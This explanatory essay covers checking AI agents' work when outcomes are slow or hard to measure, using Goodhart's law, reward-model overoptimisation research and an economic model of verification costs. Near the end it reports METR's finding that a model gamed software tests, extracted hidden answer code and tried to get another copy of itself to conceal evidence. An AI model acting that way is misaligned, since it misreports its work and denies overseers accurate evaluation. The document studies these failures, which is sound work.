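# Verifying the value of agent-produced work when outcomes are hard to measure

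## What makes the value of finished work hard to check

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Companies and laboratories use agents to write software, analyse data, draft reports and run experiments. Agents finish this work faster than people can read it, but someone still has to decide whether to use it. A small program can be easy to judge, because someone can run it and see whether it works. With a forecast or a research paper, an expert may need several days to judge its quality, or the outcome may not be known for years. Few organisations could check every item this thoroughly, so they rely on signs of quality that are quicker to check, such as a passing test or a rating.

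A manufacturer might use agents to write 10,000 supplier-risk reports a year. For each report, an agent gathers one supplier's accounts, court filings and press coverage, and estimates the chance that the supplier will fail and stop delivering. A *model judge*, an AI model that scores or accepts the work of another AI system, marks each report, and the purchasing department acts on those that pass. The manufacturer finds out whether a supplier fails only after a year or more.

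The manufacturer wants the reports to lead to fewer halted production lines and less money lost on bad contracts. The *true value* of work is what the person who commissioned it wants from it, whether or not anyone measures it. The judge's mark is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for true value, and the *proxy gap* is the difference between the value the proxy indicates and the true value of the same work. *Verification* means finding out whether finished work has the value that someone claims for it. A *trusted check* is an expensive assessment, usually by an expert or from a real outcome, that people treat as the reference for cheaper ones. Here it could be a credit analyst's own investigation or what later happens to the supplier. A report's *feedback latency* is the time between finishing it and learning how it turned out.

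Suppose the judge accepts 9,000 of the 10,000 reports. A credit analyst with time to redo them all would reject 900 of those 9,000 and pass 200 of the 1,000 that the judge rejected. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of accepted work that a trusted check would reject, is 900 out of 9,000, or 10%. The proxy gap is the difference between the 90% of all reports that the judge passes and the 83% that the analyst would pass, or seven percentage points. It is smaller because the good reports that the judge rejects offset some of the bad ones that it accepts. The manufacturer has no such analyst, so it knows only that the judge accepted 9,000 reports.

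### Why the value stays out of sight

The most obvious obstacle is that an outcome can take a long time to become clear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines feedback latency as the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, which ranges from milliseconds for a coding error that a compiler catches to years for a venture-capital investment. In the paper's economic model, waiting is costly even if nobody spends time checking, because someone remains liable for an undetected error throughout. In some work, there is no outcome to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, gives the example of agents that design clinical trials or predict their results. Nobody has run the trial, and the prediction is meant to help people decide whether to run it. A reviewer can confirm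 that the evidence is real and that the reasoning contains no obvious fallacy, but cannot confirm the conclusion.

When an outcome does arrive, it has many causes besides the quality of the work. A factory fire can bankrupt a supplier that a careful report rated as safe, and a supplier can do well for ten years after a careless report. Even without such accidents, a single outcome carries little information. Suppose two reports estimate a supplier's chance of failing within a year at 2% and 10%. The supplier's survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.09, because survival had a probability of 98% under that estimate and 90% under the other. Failure would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, but most suppliers do not fail, so it takes many outcomes to tell a good method from a mediocre one. The manufacturer's response to a report also affects what it can learn.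 If it drops a supplier after an unfavourable report, it never learns what the contract would have cost, and losing a large customer may itself cause the supplier to fail.

The judge's instructions may also leave out some aspects of quality. They may require sources, a clear estimate and a section on debt, but not mention that the purchasing department needs to know which of the supplier's plants makes its part, or whether two supposedly independent suppliers buy from the same smelter. A report can earn full marks without either fact. Catalini and colleagues observe that in work such as business strategy, the truth depends on subtle variables that are hard to measure. Longer instructions help up to a point. In their model, once a check becomes measurable, it counts as ordinary execution that a machine can take over. An example is a unit test, which runs one piece of a program and compares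 the output with the expected one. People are left to check whatever the metrics still miss, especially unusual cases.

Noticing the unusual case takes expertise, which is scarce. An analyst who has watched dozens of suppliers go under may recognise the pattern without waiting a year for the result. Catalini and colleagues treat this experience as a stock that people build up by doing the work, so a firm cannot replace one veteran with more hours from beginners. They add that an expert's pay may rise faster than the time saved, in which case each report takes less time to check but costs more.

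### Checks from formal proof to model opinion

These obstacles affect some kinds of work more than others. Checking a function that sorts a list, for example, involves nearly none of them. Ding and colleagues therefore identify the strongest independent check that each field of research allows and arrange these checks in eight levels. They use two criteria, soundness (whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether an agent can obtain a pass without being right).

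| Level | What settles the matter | Example of agent work |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier | An agent writes a mathematical proof, and a proof assistant (a program that accepts only valid steps) checks it |
| II | Executable test | A coding agent submits a program, which has to return the expected output |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | A robotic laboratory makes a thin film, and an instrument measures its conductivity |
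| IV | Grounding in sources | A literature-review agent ties each statement to a passage in a paper |
| V | Proxy or learned reward | A trained scoring model marks each step of an agent's reasoning |
| VI | Human expert judgement | An astronomer assesses an agent's reading of a spectrum |
| VII | Weak signals from other agents or from logs | Several agents discuss a question and agree on an answer |
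| VIII | A model's own judgement | A model grades a manuscript that the same model wrote |

Even the strongest checks in the table have limits. A proof assistant rejects bad proofs, but it cannot determine whether the formal statement matches the informal claim the mathematician had in mind. A passing test shows how a program behaves only on the inputs the test covers. The conductivity reading describes one film, and no instrument in the laboratory would catch an unsupported explanation that an agent attached to it. Grounding is weaker still, because an accurate citation can support a wrong conclusion.

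Ding and colleagues rank checks by their independence from the system under test, and they place human experts at level VI, below a trained scoring model, which seems odd. Persuasive text can mislead an expert but not an executable test, which is a fair reason to rank tests above experts. It is a much weaker reason to rank citation checks or learned scores above them, because an experienced analyst may notice that a report has answered the wrong question, which no citation check would reveal. The order is best read as a ranking of how hard each check is to fool, not of how much of the true value it captures. For most office work, an expert's assessment is still the best reference available before the outcome is known, and a check is "trusted" only in comparison with the alternatives.

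The levels apply to individual claims, so one piece of work usually spans several. In a supplier report, a script can recompute the debt ratios (level II), and a clerk or a program can look up the lawsuit that the report cites (level IV). The manufacturer is paying for the estimate that the supplier will fail, but only the model judge supports that estimate (level VIII) until the supplier's fate settles the question, much as an experiment would. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the interpretation beside it seem more credible. In this report, correct ratios make the untested estimate look sound.

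### Goodhart's law

A weak check can still work well for a while. On the first few hundred reports, the judge's marks may agree closely with a credit analyst's. A manager may then reasonably keep the instructions that raise the average mark, send back reports that fall short, and perhaps pay the software vendor by the acceptance rate. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well while nobody acts on it tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

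Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it forward in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The paper examines the United Kingdom's experience with a system of monetary control introduced in 1971, an experience that the reprint, Goodhart (1984), describes as "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, evidently by Goodhart, gives a fuller history. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explain some of that, but in most countries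 the breakdown was worst for the measure that the central bank had targeted.

Goodhart remarked that a pattern economists find in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The 2018 account describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper theory, but it offers two explanations for the collapse. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, a point economists call the Lucas critique. The authorities also like to show that they have met their own targets, and may look away when they see someone manipulating the figures. A purchasing manager who reports a 90% acceptance rate to the board has a similar reason not to look for a stricter judge.

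The best-known version of Goodhart's law came two decades later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audits in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is stronger than Goodhart's claim because it drops the "tend to", and taken literally it is too strong. Developers train theorem-proving agents directly against a proof assistant's verdict, which makes the verdict a target, but it remains a good measure of whether a proof is valid. The law applies when the measure is an imperfect stand-in for what people want to measure.

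Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the law more exactly as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They say this can happen in at least four ways, and argue that its importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a predictor that is trained on clean data and then used on inputs that people manipulate at a known cost to themselves. Suppliers would be in the same position as those people if they found out which documents the manufacturer's agents read.

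### What agents change

Employees also write reports to please a manager, and companies relied on proxies long before AI, but agents can produce far more work to check. If an analyst needs three hours to check one report, checking 10,000 takes 30,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 18 people. When people wrote the reports, their working hours limited the number, and a senior colleague could read a fair share of them. Agents remove that limit without giving experts more time to read. Catalini and colleagues call the economy-wide version of this imbalance the measurability gap, defined as the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably.

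Speed makes the problem worse. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the manufacturer will have 10,000 reports before it sees the first ones. If the agents have been using the parent company's accounts instead of the subsidiary's, the same mistake may run through all of those reports. Agents can also retry quickly and cheaply. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of accepting a bad report, and the agent rewrites each rejected report up to nine times. If the attempts were independent, a bad report would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of eventually passing, even if the rewrites didn't improve it. Real attempts are not independent, because a judge that objects to a flaw once will often object again, so the true figure would probably be lower. It would still be well above 10% unless the judge reached nearly the same verdict every time.

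Readers could once take tidy tables and clear prose as weak evidence that the author had spent time on the content. Agents produce both whatever the quality of the analysis, which is why Catalini and colleagues separate truly productive output from the "merely plausible". The supplier report with the wrong company's accounts in it, for example, has the same headings as the correct one and reads just as well. Ding and colleagues make the same distinction for science, where a finished manuscript need not contain a discovery. Its claim may rest on a weak comparison, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation or a result that the system picked out afterwards from many attempts. A reader who sees only the final document may have no way to tell.

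## How a measure and the value it stands for come apart

A judge's score can differ from a report's value for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. The regressional form arises when someone picks the items with the highest scores, because a high score is partly luck. The extremal form arises when this selection goes far enough to reach items unlike any on which people first compared the score with the value, so the old relationship may not hold. The causal form arises when someone acts on the score, or on something connected with it, and so breaks the link that made it informative. In the adversarial form, another party with different goals does the selecting or acting. Several forms often occur together.

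### Selecting the highest score

Suppose the manufacturer has its agent write 100 drafts of each supplier report and keeps the one that the judge marks highest. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 100. Each draft's mark P is the sum of its true value V and the judge's error E, so P = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The average draft is then worth zero, and the judge is right on average.

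To find what a draft with a given mark is worth, try predicting V by a fixed fraction of the mark, bP, and choose b so that the remainder, V − bP, has no correlation with P. The covariance of V and P is var(V), because the error is independent of the value, and the variance of P is var(V) + var(E). So b must equal var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). When variables are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the mark, and

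E[V|P] = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)),

where E[V|P] means the expected true value of a draft given its mark.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. If the value V and the error E each have a standard deviation of 1, the marks have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning draft scores about 3.5 and its value is half of that, about 1.8. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 instead, the marks spread further and the winner's score rises to about 5.6, but its value falls to about 1.1, a fifth of its score.

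The judge's mark for the winner is too high because a draft is more likely to win if the judge has overrated it. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the judge has no bias over the 100 drafts as a whole. Writing more drafts widens the gap between the winner's score and its value. With both standard deviations at 1, the best of 10 drafts scores 2.2 and is worth 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The extra drafts still help, so a manager with cheap agents might reasonably keep producing them, but it would be a mistake to read 4.6 as the value.

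Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It adds that this form seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how much to lower a high score. But lowering every mark by the same fraction corrects the manager's expectations without changing which draft ranks first. The choice changes only if some marks are known to be noisier than others, as they might be for private suppliers that publish few accounts.

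The formula also depends on how the errors are distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove it for normal errors and show that it holds approximately when the errors stay within a narrow range. They point out that in this case a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value, so a fall in true value needs another explanation. Occasional very large errors could explain it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, which is described by the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal and strong when it harms the goal. Long tails favour the strong form.

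### When more optimisation makes the work worse

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a toy example to show how selection can go from helpful to harmful. The example system has only five possible outputs, so anyone can calculate the effect of selection exactly.

| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
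| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

An output picked at random is worth 0.31 on average and scores 0.30, so the scoring looks accurate. Choosing the highest-scoring output from a small batch helps, because that output is more often c. With batches of eight, the chosen output is worth 0.68. Larger batches more often include the rare, overrated outputs d and e, which always score higher than c. The output chosen from a batch of 100 scores 0.95 but is worth 0.29, slightly less than a random pick. As batches grow further, the chosen output's true value approaches 0.10.

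Wahi then changes the scoring so that output a, which is worthless and very common, receives 0.90. Selection now lowers the true value from the start. Even a small amount of optimisation can therefore reduce the true value, and the size of the loss depends on where the scoring errors lie as well as on how hard anyone searches.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the extremal form can arise. The measure may rest on a simplified relationship that was good enough over the range people observed. For example, a judge tuned on reports of five to fifteen pages, where longer ones were usually better, may keep rewarding length at sixty pages. Alternatively, the relationship itself may change at the extreme, as the one between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More data from the ordinary range can't help with either problem unless it happens to reveal what occurs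 outside that range.

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and whose scores developers use to train other models. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score. They did this with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

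As a gauge of how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd);
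- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α governs the early gains, and β governs how fast they reverse. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. That successful prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original data.

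Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the size of the optimised language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the point at which the gold score peaked. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, did not raise the best gold score available at a given distance, and in these experiments it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to the regressional form and most of the eventual fall to the extremal one.

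The experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3-generation models. They treated another model's scores as the truth, so they could not measure the difference between the answers people choose and what those people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward that each proxy could deliver grew very slowly, roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow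 growth. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation with error-free labels and log M explained 99.0%, while with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern by likening it to picking the best of many normal draws, much like the 100 drafts above. The comparisons contain enough information to identify a good draw among only a limited number of candidates, and optimising beyond that point selects for noise. In their model, a developer should therefore let divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, but left full training and human preferences to future work.

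*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a task whose rules exist as program code, so an exact verifier could score every attempt while the model learned from a deliberately weakened one. One of the weak verifiers picked the wrong answer in 21% of selections. Training on it reduced true reward in every replication run, compared with training on the exact reward, and the reduction was statistically significant in most of them. Because it used exact rules, this result doesn't share the main weakness of the 2022 curves, though few office tasks come with such rules. A more capable judge may not solve the problem either, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that better reasoning does not necessarily make an evaluator more robust to overoptimisation.

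### A bound on the gap, and what it assumes

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) derives a limit on the error of a verifier, meaning any program or model that accepts or scores work. If the KL divergence between the outcomes a verifier reports and the true outcomes is at most ε, and the reward for any outcome lies between −C and C, then the average reward according to the verifier differs from the true average by at most C√(2ε).

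The proof takes two steps. First, the averages differ by at most 2C times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to √(ε/2). The averages therefore differ by at most 2C√(ε/2), which equals C√(2ε).

The judge passes 90% of the supplier reports and a credit analyst would pass 83%, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.02. If a pass counts as ½ and a rejection as −½, then C is ½ and the bound is ½ × √0.04, or 0.1. The true gap is 0.07, which is within the bound. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence, halving it requires a verifier with a quarter of the divergence.

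The inequality is valid, but ε describes one particular body of work. Once agents start to optimise for the verifier's approval, they produce different work, and the proof doesn't guarantee that ε stays the same. In Wahi's five-output example, the average score and the average value differ by 0.01 before any selection and by 0.66 when the system keeps the best of 100, under the same scoring rule. If a manufacturer measured ε on last year's reports and then rewarded its agents for high marks, its guarantee would apply only to last year's reports.

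Ding and Wang treat ε as an external quantity, measurable on a held-out panel of adversarial cases. That is better than measuring it on ordinary work, but the panel has to contain the errors that optimisation will later find. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the same objection to the agreement rates that developers quote for their verifiers, which come from verifiers that nobody has yet searched for weaknesses. It also describes training against a weak verifier where the reported gains did not appear on an independent panel, and the discrepancy widened as training went on.

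In Wahi's paper, the permitted error grows with the distance from the starting model. If the scoring errors span a range of width M and optimisation has used K nats of divergence, the average gap can have grown by at most M√(K/2). This bound needs no fixed ε, but it weakens quickly. With M = 1, choosing the better of two drafts uses up to 0.19 nats and allows the gap to grow by up to 0.31. To guarantee growth of no more than 0.1, the manufacturer would have to stop at 0.02 nats, which permits almost no selection. For best-of-100, the bound is above 1, so it places no constraint on the gap when scores lie between 0 and 1.

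Researchers still disagree about how fast the errors grow in practice, at least for verifiers that only accept or reject. Suppose 60% of an agent's reports are good and accepted, 10% are bad and accepted, and the judge rejects the remaining 30%, all of them bad. An ideal optimiser that raised the probability of every accepted kind of report by the same proportion would end with 86% good reports and 14% bad ones. The proxy gap, which is the acceptance rate minus the share of good reports, would grow from 10 to 14 percentage points, but bad reports would remain one in seven of those accepted. On this account, the trained model uses only exploits that the starting model already produced.

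In actual training, however, updates change parameters that the model uses for every report, so a trick that works on one report can spread to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with 64 prompts, each with one wrong answer that the verifier would accept. It kept the rate of such errors constant and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Sharing could either suppress or amplify exploitation of the errors, so the error rate alone could not predict it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers. It derives a condition under which wrong answers make up a growing share of accepted answers during training. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on its current state, so the manufacturer has to measure the errors again on the optimised agents' work.

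### Changing the score without changing the work

Besides selecting among drafts, which leaves each draft unchanged, a manager may try to raise the marks directly by changing how agents write. Suppose agents that read many court filings produce better estimates and also cite more filings, so the number of citations predicts quality. If the manager then tells agents to cite at least fifteen filings, they can comply by adding citations to a finished report, and the number no longer indicates how much an agent has read.

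Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form covers several such interventions. Someone may set the measure directly, as in the citation example or when a teacher alters grades, or may act on a cause that the measure shares with the goal. For example, teaching general test-taking skills raises the marks on two tests but weakens the correlation between them, because the remaining differences in marks depend on other factors. The intervention may still do good, as long as nobody assumes that further gains in the score will mean as much as the earlier ones.

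The causal form can occur even when people understood the original relationship perfectly. A company with an accurate map of wind speeds can still get less wind than the map shows if it covers a valley with windmills, because the windmills slow the wind. The statistical discount from the selection formula doesn't help either, because it applies to scores that arose in the same way as those in the old data. After the instruction to cite fifteen filings, a fifteenth citation may deserve no credit.

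Gao and colleagues note that in their data this form would look much like the regressional one, with the score rising faster than the value. Telling the two apart requires an experiment in which only some agents receive the new instruction and an analyst judges both groups. In a production example from Wahi, an automatic prompt change made a system adopt a model judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in finding defects stayed the same.

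### Paying for one task among several

The people who build and run agents respond to measures as well. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. Paying for the measured task makes people work harder, but it also draws their time and attention away from their other tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. If the unmeasured task is important enough and competes for the same hours, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

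In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), George Baker measures this distortion as the angle between two vectors. The first vector lists how much an hour of each task adds to the true value, and the second lists how much it adds to the metric. When the angle is zero, the metric rewards the tasks in the right proportions. At 90 degrees, effort directed by the metric adds nothing to the value.

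Suppose the manufacturer buys its reports from a vendor whose staff can either improve the sourcing or trace which plants make the supplier's parts. An hour on sourcing adds 1 unit of value and raises the judge's mark by 1. An hour on tracing adds 2 units of value and raises the mark by 0. The value arrow is therefore (1, 2), the metric arrow is (1, 0), and the angle between them is 63 degrees. If effort becomes steadily more tiring (its burden is half the sum of the squared hours) and luck doesn't affect the scores, the best bonus based on the mark achieves a share of the possible net benefit equal to the squared cosine of the angle, which here is 20%. If the mark instead rose by 2 for sourcing and 1 for tracing, the angle would be 37 degrees and the share 64%. The mark would still reward sourcing more than tracing, although tracing is worth more, but it would be far more useful because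 staff would do some of the tracing.

A perfectly precise measure can therefore be a poor target. The judge in this example makes no random errors in what it marks, so averaging more of its marks would not improve the incentive.

Occasional trusted checks can shift some effort from polish back to substance. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a researcher who divides one unit of effort between finding the truth and polishing the paper. Reviewers check the substance with probability q and otherwise rely on appearances. Honest effort e brings a reward of f(e), with diminishing returns, and polishing brings (1 − q)γ(1 − e), where γ is how effective polish is when nobody checks. The researcher adds honest effort until its marginal return, f′(e), falls to that of polishing, (1 − q)γ.

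For illustration, let f(e) = e − e²/2 and γ = 0.8. If reviewers check every paper, all effort is honest. If they check half, 60% is, and if they check a tenth, only 28% is. If writing tools raised γ to 1.2 while reviewers still checked a tenth, honest effort would drop to zero. You and colleagues emphasise this collapse and argue that it can occur in a field whose published results still look reliable. The model probably makes the collapse too easy, since a paper that fails a check loses only the benefit of its polish. A penalty for failing would make honest effort worthwhile at lower rates of checking, and so would work whose first hour of honest effort is extremely valuable.

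### Gaming the measure on purpose

None of these mechanisms requires intent to deceive. A draft can win by luck, without any attempt to mislead the judge, and reinforcement learning can make an exploit more common just because it earned a high score. The manager who demands fifteen citations may sincerely want better reports. In the economic models, people respond to rewards and need not lie.

Even the adversarial form does not always involve a lie. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in it, where an incentive leads someone to raise the measure in a way its designer didn't foresee. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A vendor paid by the manufacturer's acceptance rate could write 100 drafts of each report, score them with a copy of the judge and deliver only the highest-scoring one. The manufacturer would see marks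 of around 3.5 and might assume the vendor's ordinary work was that good. The vendor would be deceiving the manufacturer if it hid the discarded drafts or wrote text designed to confuse the judge.

AI agents can game a measure too, and how an evaluator scores that behaviour can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. It defined cheating as any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one case, the model put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information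 about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

When METR followed its usual practice and marked these attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

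Each way of scoring measures something slightly different. Treating a cheating attempt as a failure can understate ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Treating it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the huge interval. All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since an undetected attempt would count as an ordinary success in each. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can also affect the cheating rate, so another evaluator might find a different rate in the same model.

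METR defines cheating by what the model did, regardless of intent. But it also concluded, from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI had shared, that the model had some tendency to hide misbehaviour. The incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough for people to catch. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

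## What happens when checking costs more than producing

An undetected exploit would matter less if someone checked every piece of work, but a check can cost far more than the work did. Suppose an agent writes a supplier report for $5, and a credit analyst who earns $80 an hour needs three hours to check it. The check costs $240, or 48 times as much as the report. Catalini and colleagues built an economic model around this imbalance. Their model offers an explanation of why firms use agents' work without checking it, and why the amount of unchecked work may grow.

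### Two costs and four zones of work

The model places every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, in order of how hard it is to automate. In its simplest version, the cost of having an agent do task i is

c_A(i) = i / K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can draw on, such as published research and a firm's own records. Firms give a task to agents when this cost is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The share of tasks that meet this condition is m_A. It equals wK until it reaches 1, so if agents can affordably do 80% of tasks, a 25% rise in K brings them to 100%.

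The cost of checking task i is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S,

where t_fb is the feedback latency and S is the checker's stock of experience. A supplier's fate might take a year, or 2,000 working hours, to become clear. An analyst experienced enough to judge it in three hours has in effect shortened the wait by a factor of 667. With S at 667, the formula gives the same $240 as before. A beginner who needs twelve hours has an S of 167 and costs $960 at the same wage.

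People check a task only if the cost of checking it, c_H, is below a budget B, the most anyone will pay for the check. The share of tasks that meet this condition is m_H, and the measurability gap is Δm = m_A − m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both this condition and the one for m_A. The two conditions divide all work into four zones, shown here for m_A = 0.8, m_H = 0.5 and s_v = 0.4.

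| Zone | Can agents do it affordably? | Can people check it affordably? | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40% | Recomputing a supplier's debt ratios |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 40% | Estimating the chance that a supplier will fail |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10% | Repairing a machine, which then either runs or doesn't |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 10% | Judging whether a supplier's owner will keep a promise |

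In this example, agents can affordably do 40% of all tasks without anyone being able to affordably check the results. This share is m_A − s_v. The gap Δm is only 0.3 because it subtracts all of m_H, including the 10% of tasks that people can check but agents can't affordably do. Those tasks shouldn't offset the unchecked ones, since being able to check a machine repair doesn't make an unchecked supplier forecast any safer. If m_A and m_H were both 0.5 and s_v were 0.1, the gap would be zero and the unchecked share would still be 40%.

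Catalini and colleagues say that m_A − s_v drives the risk, but they use Δm as a simpler proxy in their equation for how far agents drift from human intentions. The two quantities differ by exactly the size of the artisan zone, so the proxy is accurate only while that zone is small.

### Why a firm may skip the check

Checking all 9,000 accepted reports would cost the manufacturer $2.16 million. If each of the 900 bad ones causes $4,000 of damage on average, and a check would catch them all, the checks would prevent $3.6 million of damage, well over what they cost. But part of that damage may fall on other people, such as customers whose orders arrive late. If the manufacturer bears only half of it, its own loss is $1.8 million. It then saves $360,000 by skipping the checks, while the other people affected lose $1.8 million.

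In the model, the harm from unchecked work is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do and s is the share of that work that people can affordably check. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely agents follow what people want. In the four-zone example, people can check half of the tasks that agents do (0.4 out of 0.8), so s is 0.5. With τ at 0.9, the harmful part is 5% of all agent work. Catalini and colleagues call X a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks like ordinary output and uses real resources but doesn't deliver what people wanted.

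A firm sets its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus ℓX, where ℓ is what the firm pays for each unit of harm. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and damage to its reputation raise ℓ. When ℓ is zero, checking brings the firm no benefit, so it spends as little as it can. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm. Reputation alone would probably be a weak substitute in the manufacturer's case, since a year may pass before anyone notices a bad report, and by then the loss may be hard to trace to the report.

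Even a firm that paid for all of its own mistakes might check too little, because checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that competitors can use for free. The problem is worse if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work. A vendor that spends $240 checking each report can't match the price of one that spends nothing, so careful vendors may leave the market.

### The supply of future checkers

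Junior analysts learn to recognise a failing supplier by doing the routine work that agents now take over. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting loss of training the missing junior loop. In their simplified equation, experience grows with the time that people spend on ordinary work (T) and on deliberate practice (P), and fades at a rate d, so that

dS/dt = T + P − dS.

If T and P stay constant, S settles at (T + P)/d. In a profession whose members do no separate practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, if agents take over 60% of the ordinary work, experience eventually falls by 60% and each check costs 2.5 times as much at the same wage. The cost of a check rises slowly, though. It is 31% higher after five years and 61% higher after ten, so a firm that automates junior work saves money long before it bears most of the added cost.

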